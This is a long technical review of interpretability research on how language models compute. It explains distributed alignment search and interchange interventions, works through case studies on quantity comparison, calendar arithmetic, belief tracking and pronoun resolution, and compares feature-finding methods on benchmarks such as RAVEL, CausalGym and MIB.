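In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models were from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

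A person would probably convert both lengths to the same unit and then compare them. But one can also compare the numbers with each other, compare the units with each other, and add the results. With logarithms to base 10, this gives:

log(110/1.2) + log(0.01/1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The number favours 110 cm, but the unit favours 1.2 m slightly more, so 1.2 m is larger.

Sasaki and colleagues ran DAS for both algorithms and for two others, one that stores the units separately and one that stores all four parts of the question separately. They divided 1,024 dimensions among each algorithm's variables. At the last token of the second unit in Qwen3-4B, the algorithm that compares numbers and units separately had the highest IIA at every reported layer. IIA for the converted lengths was above chance but consistently lower. The other models showed the same pattern.

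A model that computed both differences exactly would always be right, because their sum is the exact difference between the quantities. The models made many mistakes when the two quantities were close, so they probably use rougher comparisons. A separate statistical analysis of how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer supports this. For near ties, the true difference explained only 2 percent of the variation in that preference, while two facts alone, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76 percent.

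### Months, weekdays and base-10 addition

Llama-3.1-8B can usually answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research found that language models represent the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, which suggests that the model might start at August and move six places around the circle. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

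Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *Arithmetic in the Wild* by asking the model questions about months, weekdays and hours. They also gave it ordinary sums such as "6+8=" for comparison.

DAS was first used to find the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer at the prompt's last token. For example, suppose the base prompt is for the month two months after April, and the source prompt is for the month six months after October. Copying the starting month from the source into the base should produce December, two months after October. The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums.

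The results indicate that the model combines the starting point and the number to add in the MLP of layer 18. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. Just before this MLP, IIA for both inputs was above 95 percent on all three kinds of question. Just after it, IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower. IIA for the answer reached 100 percent after layer 18.

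#### The swap that separates the two explanations

These scores fit both explanations, since moving around a circle and adding numbers would each combine the inputs into a value that leads to February. To tell them apart, Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from a question about months into an ordinary sum. The model should output a month or its number if the subspace contained the month, but the total before conversion if it contained that total.

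| Source question | Prediction if the subspace contains the month | Prediction if it contains the total |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after August | February or 2 | 14 |
| One month after February | March or 3 | 3 |
| Three months after December | March or 3 | 15 |

In more than 60 percent of the swaps, the model output the total or the total plus 100. It never output a month. Questions with the same answer but different totals, like the last two in the table, always led to different numbers. The extra 100 may appear because totals in questions about months are small, so the model can answer them without representing the hundreds digit.

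DAS learned the subspaces for each task separately and never trained on swaps between tasks, so training could not have fitted the directions to this result. The result is therefore much stronger evidence than a high IIA on the training task.

Copying in the reverse direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, also tended to produce the predicted answer, February. For months, such swaps gave the predicted answer about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40 percent for all three kinds of question.

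#### Why the model makes mistakes

Llama correctly answered every question about months when the total was 12 or less, as in four months after January, but only 55 percent when it was higher, as in four months after November. The higher totals would be no harder if the model found its answers by moving around a circle.

The swaps help locate these mistakes. For example, the model answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but copying its internal state from that question into its run on an addition problem can make it output 30, the correct total for 10 plus 20. Swaps from months questions that the model had answered incorrectly produced the correct total 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

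Probes found the months arranged in a circle in the model's activations at the token for the starting month, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. The layout of the months in activation space was therefore a poor guide to how the model calculates with them.

#### How the model adds

The model represents a total as a position on each of several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n is at the angle 2πn/T. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year. The number 14 is four tenths of the way around the circle with period 10, and at the position for even numbers on the circle with period 2.

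Moving the activations to the positions for a different total changed the answer to match. For "four months after March", moving from 7 to 6 should change July to June. But the changes were reliable only when the researchers made the circles ten times as large as normal. They note that these features alone may therefore not fully override the rest of the computation.

They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in layer 18's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. Each neuron of the 28 follows one of the periods, and neurons with the same period together compute the total's position on the circle for that period.

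The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

### Who believes what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested a language model on short stories about two characters who may not know what the other has done. In one story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of the characters believes a container holds.

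If the question is about Carla and her container, the answer is coffee. The model could find the word "coffee" as soon as it reads the question and carry that word forward to the answer, or it could carry forward only a reference to the second drink in the story and look up the word later.

To distinguish these possibilities, Prakash and colleagues used a source story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks. Carla's drink is now tea, and it comes first. They copied the state of the prompt's last token into the original run. There are three possible results:

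- If the state contains the word, the answer should change to tea.
- If it contains a reference to the first drink, the answer should change to beer.
- If it contains only Carla's name, the answer should stay coffee.

In Llama-3-70B, copying the state at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer. Copying it at layer 56 or later changed the answer to tea in all 80 test cases. The model therefore first identifies the drink's place in the story and looks up the word a few layers later.

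These swaps copied the whole state, but those at layers 34 to 52 did not simply transfer the source's answer, since "beer" is not the answer to either story's question.

Other swaps traced the earlier steps, showing that in layers 20 to 34 the tokens for the characters and objects carry information about their order. By layers 33 to 38, this information is also at the tokens for the drinks, where the model can match it to the question. Prakash and colleagues call this mechanism a lookback. The model puts one copy of a reference beside information it may use later and another at the token where that information will be used, so that attention can match the two copies.

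A similar pattern appeared when the story said whether one character could see the other. The researchers took a story in which the character could not see what the other did, so that the right answer was "unknown", and replaced some of the model's states with those from a story in which the character could. Replacing only the states at the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Neither worked in between, but replacing both together worked from layer 10 onwards. One would expect this if the model needs two matching copies of a reference. The experiments could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves with that reference.

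For Llama-3-70B, the researchers also isolated smaller subspaces by learning which of the main directions of variation in the activations to swap. They repeated the whole-state swaps on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B and got similar results. They tested only stories that the model had answered correctly. When they added a third character, none of the three models could consistently solve the version with visibility.

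### Longer lists

With only two characters, each is either first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined what happens when a model has to distinguish more items.

Their base prompt might say that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and ask what Tim loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Copying the last token's state into the base gives a different answer for each of three explanations:

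| What the copied state contains | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the right pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A direct reference to the answer (pie) | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position predicted only about 20 percent of the answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the predicted position, so the model had only an approximate position for these groups. It also used the name and the direct reference, in proportions that depended on which item in the group the question asked for.

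The third explanation needed another test, because "pie" is also the source's answer. The researchers changed the source so that Ann loved cod, which the base never mentions. A swap at the same layer did not produce "cod", but a swap one layer later did. The model therefore represented the answer at the earlier layer as a reference, which it could not resolve in the base, and at the later layer as the word itself.

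Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a model that combined all three mechanisms to predict the probability of each answer after a swap. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, its predictions for Gemma-2 2B scored 0.95 on average. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. The three mechanisms appeared in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

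These findings limit what we can conclude from the stories about beliefs. Looking up a drink by its position works well with two characters, but a model probably also needs other mechanisms when there are many.

### Whose pronoun is whose

Language models also have to keep track of which pronoun belongs to which person. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave them short texts with a missing pronoun.

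In one example, a technician has a bad day, and the first sentence calls the technician "they". The second sentence is about a customer and uses "she". The third returns to the technician and has a gap where the pronoun should be.

The right answer is "they". The researchers tested three mechanisms, each of which gives a different answer here:

- Group binding connects the technician with the pronoun in the first sentence and gives "they".
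- Recency repeats the latest pronoun and gives "she".
- Stereotype uses the pronoun that people most often associate with the job and gives "he".

They used Boundless DAS to look for each mechanism at every second layer of six models. The table shows the highest IIA in percent.

| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 78 | 78 | 74 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 78 | 78 | 60 |
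| OLMo-2 7B | 94 | 64 | 67 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 62 | 72 | 76 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 | 76 | 84 |

No mechanism was strongest in every model. Two mechanisms can both score highly on these mixed data because they often predict the same pronoun, so the researchers also tested each learned subspace on data designed to separate the mechanisms. In Qwen2.5 7B, the recency subspace scored 90 percent on one dataset where the other two scored 32 and 39 percent. On another dataset, recency scored 53 percent, group binding 94 and stereotype 81. Recency therefore has a distinct subspace, but the group binding and stereotype subspaces overlap.

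The source texts in these separate datasets mention only one person, so the answer that group binding predicts is also the correct answer to the source text. A subspace that contained the finished answer could therefore score well too.

Trinley and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had done. Across ten models with up to 72 billion parameters, the combined predictions scored between 0.915 and 0.995 for similarity to the models' pronoun probabilities after whole-state swaps. Recency alone scored between 0.856 and 0.985. These scores measure similarity between probabilities, not the share of answers explained, although the paper describes the combined result as explaining 91 to 99.5 percent of behaviour.

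Leaving out group binding lowered the score by at most 0.024 and sometimes raised it. So group binding added little to the predictions, even though DAS had found a subspace for it in all six models. A successful swap shows that a subspace can change the answer, but not how much the model relies on it when several mechanisms compete.

Experiments on attention heads support the idea of competition. In Qwen2.5 7B, disabling one head that copied the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent on a small set of test sentences. In OLMo-2 7B, disabling 11 heads that carried the connection between a job and its pronoun lowered accuracy from 80 to 16 percent, while disabling 11 random heads made no difference.

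### Carries in written-out reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, so they can keep intermediate results in the text as well as in their activations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looked for the carried digit in Olmo-3-7B while the model added numbers step by step. Probes could read the carry from the activations, but Boundless DAS mostly failed to control it.

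The test used pairs of sums in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and a swap that altered any other digit counted as a failure. A simpler swap copied the full layer 27 activations of the eight tokens before the calculation of the relevant column. It did even worse than Boundless DAS, producing the predicted answer in none of 64 pairs. Because this swap copied everything at those tokens, a poor choice of directions there cannot be the only reason Boundless DAS failed.

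The written steps did affect the result. Other versions of the model answered more accurately when given reasoning written by the fully trained version than when given reasoning from earlier versions. Preventing the fully trained version from attending to a step that used a carry also changed its later predictions more than hiding a random step. The swaps may have failed because the model can reread the carry from its own text, which the swap leaves unchanged. The paper suggests other explanations, including that the carry is spread over many places or represented nonlinearly, and its experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

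Sasaki and colleagues did not test reasoning models because such models may spread the information for a comparison over many tokens as they write, which would make it unclear where and when to intervene.

### What these cases leave untested

The successful cases involve short texts built from templates, and algorithms with one to four intermediate variables that people wrote before the search began. Muratore and Mathis object that writing the algorithm first requires researchers to guess how a model works before studying it, and restricts the method to tasks that someone can specify completely. The lists of names illustrate the risk of guessing. An algorithm based on position fitted short lists well, and researchers found its weakness only when they tried longer lists and added rival explanations.

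Some studies of grammar are done without a full algorithm. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), DAS learns a single direction from pairs of closely matched inputs, with the source input's answer as the label. The paper measures how far the swap shifts the odds towards that answer, so its scores are not comparable with IIA. This approach can find where a grammatical distinction affects the output without explaining the steps that produce that output.

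Model size also limits these findings. Most of the models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the largest that any of these studies searched with DAS has 32 billion. The experiments on the 405-billion-parameter Llama copied whole states because learning subspaces would have taken too much computing power. All of the models have publicly available weights, which outside researchers need to change activations during a run. The weights of the strongest current models are not public, so only the companies that own those models can check whether they use the same mechanisms.

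## How learned subspaces compare with other ways of finding features

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one of several methods for choosing which part of a network's activations to swap. Researchers can compare these methods directly by testing each one's choice with the same interchange interventions. However, the methods differ in what they learn from, and DAS trains on the same kind of swap used for scoring.

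### What each method learns from

| Method | What it finds | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | The network's own coordinates | Nothing |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions along which activations vary most | Activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | The units of a second network, which rewrites activations as a few active units from a large dictionary | Activations |
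| Difference of class means | The direction between the average activations for two values of a variable | Activations labelled with the variable's value |
| Linear probe | The direction that best predicts the variable's value | Activations labelled with the variable's value |
| Mask over neurons | A group of neurons | The network's outputs after swaps |
| DAS | A subspace | The network's outputs after swaps |

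PCA and sparse autoencoders produce many features but don't identify which ones match a given variable, so researchers need labels or interchange interventions to select them.

The methods can give different results on the two-unit network. Its average hidden state is (0.77, 0.81) when x₁ is 1 and (−0.17, 0.47) when x₁ is 0. The difference is (0.94, 0.34), which is exactly the direction that represents x₁. A linear probe would find the same direction, but PCA would not, because the four hidden states form a square and vary equally in every direction. A mask can only choose h₁, h₂ or both, so it can get at most 15 of the 16 swaps right.

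The difference of means works here because x₁ and x₂ are independent. If x₂ were usually 1 when x₁ was 1, the two averages would also differ in x₂, and the direction would mix the variables. DAS can avoid this problem if its training pairs include cases where the two variables require different answers.

### RAVEL: changing one attribute and keeping the rest

RAVEL, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced together with multi-task DAS, includes 3,552 cities, for example, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. Its score has two parts:

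- Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value.
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged.

The overall score, called Disentangle, is the average of the two. Multi-task DAS trains for both parts by minimizing

L = L_cause + (1/m) Σ L_iso(A)

where the sum runs over the m other attributes. L_cause is the cross-entropy loss when the correct result is the source's value, and L_iso(A) is the loss when a prompt asks about attribute A and the answer should stay the same. Huang and colleagues changed the training of the neuron mask in the same way.

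The table gives the overall scores in percent for Llama 2 7B on entities and prompts not used in training. The adversarial probe searches for a subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
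| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The scores generally rise with the amount of supervision. They look less impressive next to a swap that copies nothing, which would score about 50 percent. That swap would almost never change the target attribute, but it would leave every other attribute alone, and the model answers most of the test prompts correctly. PCA and the sparse autoencoder score below this baseline.

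The average can also hide weak control of the target attribute. When Sun and colleagues ran multi-task DAS on Llama 3 8B, the swaps changed the target attribute of Nobel laureates only 56 percent of the time, though they preserved other attributes 93.5 percent of the time.

The sparse autoencoder had two disadvantages in this comparison. Huang and colleagues selected its units with a linear classifier, not with swaps. It also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so converting them to dictionary units and back can change the model's answer even when the right units are swapped. The other methods use exactly reversible maps.

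With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace learned for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62 percent of the time. Multi-task DAS mostly avoided such side effects, using about 4 percent of the dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

Multi-task DAS still could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself ties these attributes together. Iso also varied with depth, rising for the country subspace from about 50 percent at layer 8 to 80 percent at layer 16.

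### CausalGym: minimal pairs and arbitrary answers

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares methods on 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from an earlier collection of grammar tests. Each task uses minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one relevant feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The swap copies the value along a single direction, so no method can gain an advantage by using a larger subspace.

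The score measures how far the swap shifts the odds from the base's answer to the source's answer:

effect = ln[(p(is)/p(are)) × (p′(are)/p′(is))]

Here p is the probability before the swap and p′ is the probability after it. If the model gives "is" a probability of 80 percent and "are" 10 percent, and the swap reverses these probabilities, the effect is ln(8 × 8), or about 4.2. Arora and colleagues took the effect at the best position in the sentence for each layer, then averaged these effects over the layers.

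Because DAS trains on the model's outputs, it might succeed by forcing an answer that the model would not normally connect with the feature. The researchers tested this with control tasks, which keep the sentences but replace the expected words with arbitrary ones. In a task about gender, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". They then measured selectivity, which is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

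The table shows both measures for the largest model tested, Pythia 6.9B. K-means sorts activations into two clusters without labels and uses the direction between their centres. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference between class means for how much the activations vary in each direction.

| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
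| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| K-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS multiplied the odds by a typical factor of about 21,000, compared with 31 for the probe. But on a logarithmic scale, it achieved about three quarters of that effect with the arbitrary words too. DAS was slightly more selective than the probe in the three smallest models, which had up to 70 million parameters, and less selective in the six larger ones. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from access to the model's outputs during training.

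The arbitrary words in the control tasks divide the sentences into the same two groups as the original words, so a probe or a difference of means gives the same direction for both tasks. DAS learns a new direction for the new words. Its low selectivity therefore shows that it can find a direction for almost any answer, so a large effect alone is weak evidence that the model already used that direction. However, the control tasks don't prove that the directions DAS found for the real tasks are artificial.

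A large effect can also mislead because the scale has no upper limit. A later reanalysis found that some learned directions changed the output more than swapping the whole state did.

The poor result for linear discriminant analysis illustrates the difference between detecting a feature and controlling it. The method favours directions in which activations vary little within each class. Such a direction can separate the classes well, but a swap along it probably copies too small a difference to affect the output. The methods agreed more closely on where to intervene. In two case studies on a 1-billion-parameter model, DAS and probes largely picked out the same positions in the sentence at each layer.

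### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL and CausalGym each cover one kind of task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has a track for locating causal variables in multiple-choice questions, addition, facts about cities and sentences with two names. Entrants submit a map into new coordinates, its inverse and the coordinates they assign to each variable. The organizers score submissions on test data that entrants cannot see.

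MIB helps the unsupervised methods more than RAVEL did. It trains a mask on interchange interventions to choose among principal components or sparse-autoencoder units, as it does for neurons. Every method except whole-state patching therefore uses these interventions to learn which coordinates to select, but only DAS also uses them to learn the coordinates themselves.

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in parentheses is for the best layer. The first two columns are for the position of the right answer, in simple questions about object colours and in school science questions. Muratore and Mathis added the random subspaces in 2026.

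| Method | Position, colours | Position, science | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
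| Whole-state patching | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | – | – | – |

The benchmark is designed so that a swap that does nothing is right for about a third of the pairs for position, a quarter for the carry and half for facts about cities. Random subspaces score almost exactly the same in the cases Muratore and Mathis report. DAS averages 58 percent for a city's country, which is only about 8 points better than no swap.

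Across all the models Mueller and colleagues tested on these tasks, DAS had a higher average over layers than the neuron mask in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was the carry in Gemma-2 2B, where DAS scored 31 percent and the neuron mask scored 33 percent. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for that model as no better than chance, and suggest that the models may have no variable for the carry or may represent it nonlinearly.

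For the sentences with two names, the benchmark measures the error in predicting how strongly GPT-2 small prefers one name to the other, so lower is better. For the identity of the repeated name, DAS had an error of 2.08, compared with 2.35 for neurons. For the name's position, the error for DAS was only slightly lower, at 2.20 compared with 2.22.

Sparse autoencoders did worse than plain neurons. Their average over layers was lower in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 points. At the best layer they were ahead in three comparisons, each time by one point. The comparisons used publicly available autoencoders trained by other researchers, and variables that Mueller and colleagues had chosen beforehand. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody has proposed yet, which MIB does not score.

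### Newer entries

The simpler of the two nonlinear extensions of DAS from the 2025 competition, which only adds tanh, helped with continents and languages as well as countries. Arad and colleagues report that it raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to 84 percent on continents and from 63 to 72 percent on languages. It did not help with the carry, scoring 53 percent compared with 54 percent for DAS. Nobody submitted results for the science questions or the sentences with two names.

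A 2026 method suggests that the weak results of sparse autoencoders do not apply to unsupervised features in general. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided activation space into many regions, each with a centre and a few directions along which activations vary around it. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, learns the regions without labels. To match them to a variable, the researchers trained a mask on swaps, as MIB does for sparse autoencoders. These are the best-layer scores for Gemma-2 2B in percent:

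| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the right answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

The regions' centres alone were enough for facts about cities, but removing the directions inside each region cut accuracy from 80 to 39 percent for the position of the right answer. Shafran and colleagues learned the regions from the benchmark's own training inputs, so the regions may suit these tasks better than features learned from general text would. They also scored their method on the validation data and took the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues.

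### Why DAS comes first

DAS may do better because it finds directions that other methods miss. Memorizing training examples cannot alone explain its advantage, because RAVEL and MIB both test on new ones. Learning from swaps doesn't fully explain it either, since the neuron mask also learns from swaps. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions across several neurons are generally better units of analysis than single neurons.

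DAS has much more freedom to fit the data than a mask. In Gemma-2 2B, a mask has one learned number for each of 2,304 neurons, while a DAS subspace for a city's country, with an eighth as many dimensions, has about 660,000. The two methods therefore differ in both their choice of directions and their flexibility, and the published scores do not separate these effects.

The other explanation is that DAS is trained directly to produce successful swaps, which the benchmarks measure. Mueller and colleagues call its first place "not surprising" for this reason, and treat its score as a target for unsupervised methods. The control tasks in CausalGym support this explanation, since the probe scores higher than DAS once the effect on arbitrary words is subtracted.

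A further test by Muratore and Mathis supports the same conclusion. They trained a controller to make Gemma-2 2B give a chosen answer by changing activations only within a fixed subspace, without copying anything from a source prompt. For the position of the right answer, the controller produced the requested answer 81.7 percent of the time in a DAS subspace, 83.9 percent in a subspace of principal components of the same size, and 34.2 percent in a random one. On MIB's swaps for the same variable and model, DAS had scored 93 percent at the best layer and principal components 81 percent. DAS lost this advantage on the controller's task, which differed from the one it was trained on, but both subspaces still did far better than a random one.

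## When an algorithm fits only some inputs

Many benchmark scores for distributed alignment search (DAS) fall well short of 100 percent, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ask whether an algorithm that predicts 70 percent of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. The algorithm may describe the network roughly on every input, so that any swap can fail, or exactly on some inputs while the network does something else on the rest. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that succeed, can be the same in both cases.

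### Two networks with the same score

Suppose a researcher tests an algorithm on ten inputs, numbered 1 to 10, and tries swaps within each of the 45 pairs. For simplicity, assume that the swap works in both directions or in neither for each pair.

In network A, the nine pairs that include input 10 fail. In network B, the nine pairs of consecutive inputs fail, from 1 and 2 through 9 and 10. Both networks therefore have an IIA of 36/45, or 80 percent. They differ in how many inputs a researcher can put in one group while keeping the IIA within the group above a threshold.

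| Lowest acceptable IIA | Largest group, network A | Largest group, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 9 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 6 |
| 80 percent | 10 | 10 |

Without input 10, the algorithm describes network A exactly. In network B, no single input causes all the failures, and the largest group without a failure has only five inputs, such as 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The table also shows that a researcher who accepts more failures can cover more inputs.

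### Different algorithms for different inputs

In 2020, Geiger and colleagues looked for large sets of sentence pairs on which every swap in BERT agreed with their algorithm. In 2021, they did the same for 1,000 examples of a harder inference task, which took a million swaps at each place they tested. One failed swap is enough to keep an input out of such a set. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the researcher choose the lowest acceptable IIA, and use other algorithms for the inputs that the first one does not fit.

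In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Each candidate algorithm stores one quantity before computing the answer: a single number (x, y or z), the sum of two numbers, or the total. The candidate that stores the total is trivial, because swapping the total just copies the answer. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was therefore 100 percent at every layer, but it doesn't explain the intermediate steps.

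DAS found x, y and z separately up to layer 4, and by layer 11 it found only the total. Between these layers, no informative candidate algorithm fitted every input. The algorithm that stores x + y fitted better than those that store x + z or y + z, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and so has access to x, but not z, when it processes y.

A combined algorithm divides the inputs among the candidates. For example, one could propose the following:

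- If x is 3 or less, store x + y and then add z.
- If x is between 4 and 6, store y + z and then add x.
- If x is above 6, compute the total directly.

On the input (2, 5, 4), this algorithm stores 7. On (5, 5, 4), it stores 9. In the actual experiments, a program divides the inputs according to the results of swaps:

1. For each candidate, try swaps between every two inputs, using the subspace that DAS has learned for that candidate. A pair gets one point if both directions succeed and half a point if only one does. The average is the IIA.
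2. Sort the inputs by their points and add them to a group, one at a time, for as long as the group's IIA stays above the threshold.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat the procedure on the rest.
4. Assign any remaining inputs to the trivial algorithm.

Pîslar and colleagues call the combined model's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) its faithfulness, and the share of inputs assigned an informative algorithm its strength. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength.

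At layer 7 of the adding network, combinations covered more inputs than their parts when the threshold was 90 percent or higher. This advantage disappeared at 80 percent. Similarly, networks A and B become indistinguishable in the last row of the table.

The other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 could work out the part in brackets first, or it could apply the outer "not" to each part and evaluate "X or not Y". At layer 10, with a threshold of 100 percent, no single algorithm in the reported combinations covered more than about half of the inputs. One combination covered 88 percent. It stores the operator in front of X on some inputs, and on others it stores the value of X after applying both the inner and outer operators.

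Some of this gain follows automatically from the method, because inputs that one candidate fails on are tried again with the next. The scores also count only swaps within a group, which leaves out swaps where the base and source belong to different algorithms. In the logic task, the researchers trained DAS on pairs of the same 64 inputs that they later sorted and scored. The 88 percent figure may therefore overstate how well the combination describes the network.

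A combination can also use several mechanisms on the same input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added two mechanisms to the positional one to explain how models look up items in long lists. Their combined model weights each mechanism and represents position as a bell curve that is wider for items in the middle of the list. Replacing the bell curve with an exact position lowered the model's similarity to the network's probabilities from 0.95 to 0.85, so the closer fit required a less exact position as well as the extra mechanisms.

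### Finding a missing variable

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues use groups of inputs to work out what an algorithm lacks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a subspace or other part of the network that fits a variable better than chance but not perfectly.
3. Test swaps between every two inputs, and search for large groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs succeed in both directions.
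4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and examine what distinguishes the groups.

They tried this on GPT-2 small after training it on a logic task with six tokens. The answer depends on three comparisons:

- o₁ is true if the third and fifth tokens differ.
- o₂ is true if the first and sixth tokens differ.
- o₃ is true if the second and fourth tokens match.

Li and colleagues studied a task whose answer is "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", starting with an algorithm whose only variable was that answer. Using DAS, they found a direction for this variable at an early token in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78 percent. The swap results divided the inputs into two groups, and swaps often succeeded within a group but rarely between groups. "o₁ and o₂" was always false in one group and always true in the other.

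This is what one would expect if the direction carried only o₃. Call the missing variable o₄, which is true when o₁ and o₂ both are. Each comparison is true half the time, so o₄ is true for a quarter of inputs. For random pairs, swapping o₃ would give these results:

| o₄ in the base | o₄ in the source | Share of pairs | Swaps that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | All |
| True | True | 1/16 | All |
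| False | True | 3/16 | Half |
| True | False | 3/16 | Half |

When o₄ is false in both inputs, the answer equals o₃, so copying o₃ copies the answer. When o₄ is true in both, both answers are true and the swap changes nothing. When o₄ is true in only one input, the swap gives the predicted answer only if o₃ is true in the source. Overall, the swap should give the predicted answer in 13/16 of cases, or 81 percent, close to the 78 percent observed.

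Li and colleagues therefore added o₄ to the algorithm. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect match for it at a later token in layer 7 and a partial match at another token in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs by the results of swaps at the layer 5 site, the groups differed in o₁, which completed the algorithm. A separate search for o₃ led back to the early token in layer 7, as expected from the explanation. The finished algorithm also differs from "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which always gives the same answers but through different steps.

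Li and colleagues do not give an IIA for the whole completed algorithm. The 78 percent and the nearly perfect match are for different variables at different places, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. The researchers also knew the formula in advance and gave one of their classifiers the values of o₁, o₂ and o₃. Finding a missing variable would be harder without knowing which input properties to examine.

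In a second experiment, Gemma-2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position. Interchange interventions succeeded in both directions for only 24 percent of pairs. The procedure separated questions about the first three statements and the last one from questions about the other six. This matches an earlier result from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who checked each position and found that the hypothesis works less well for statements in the middle.

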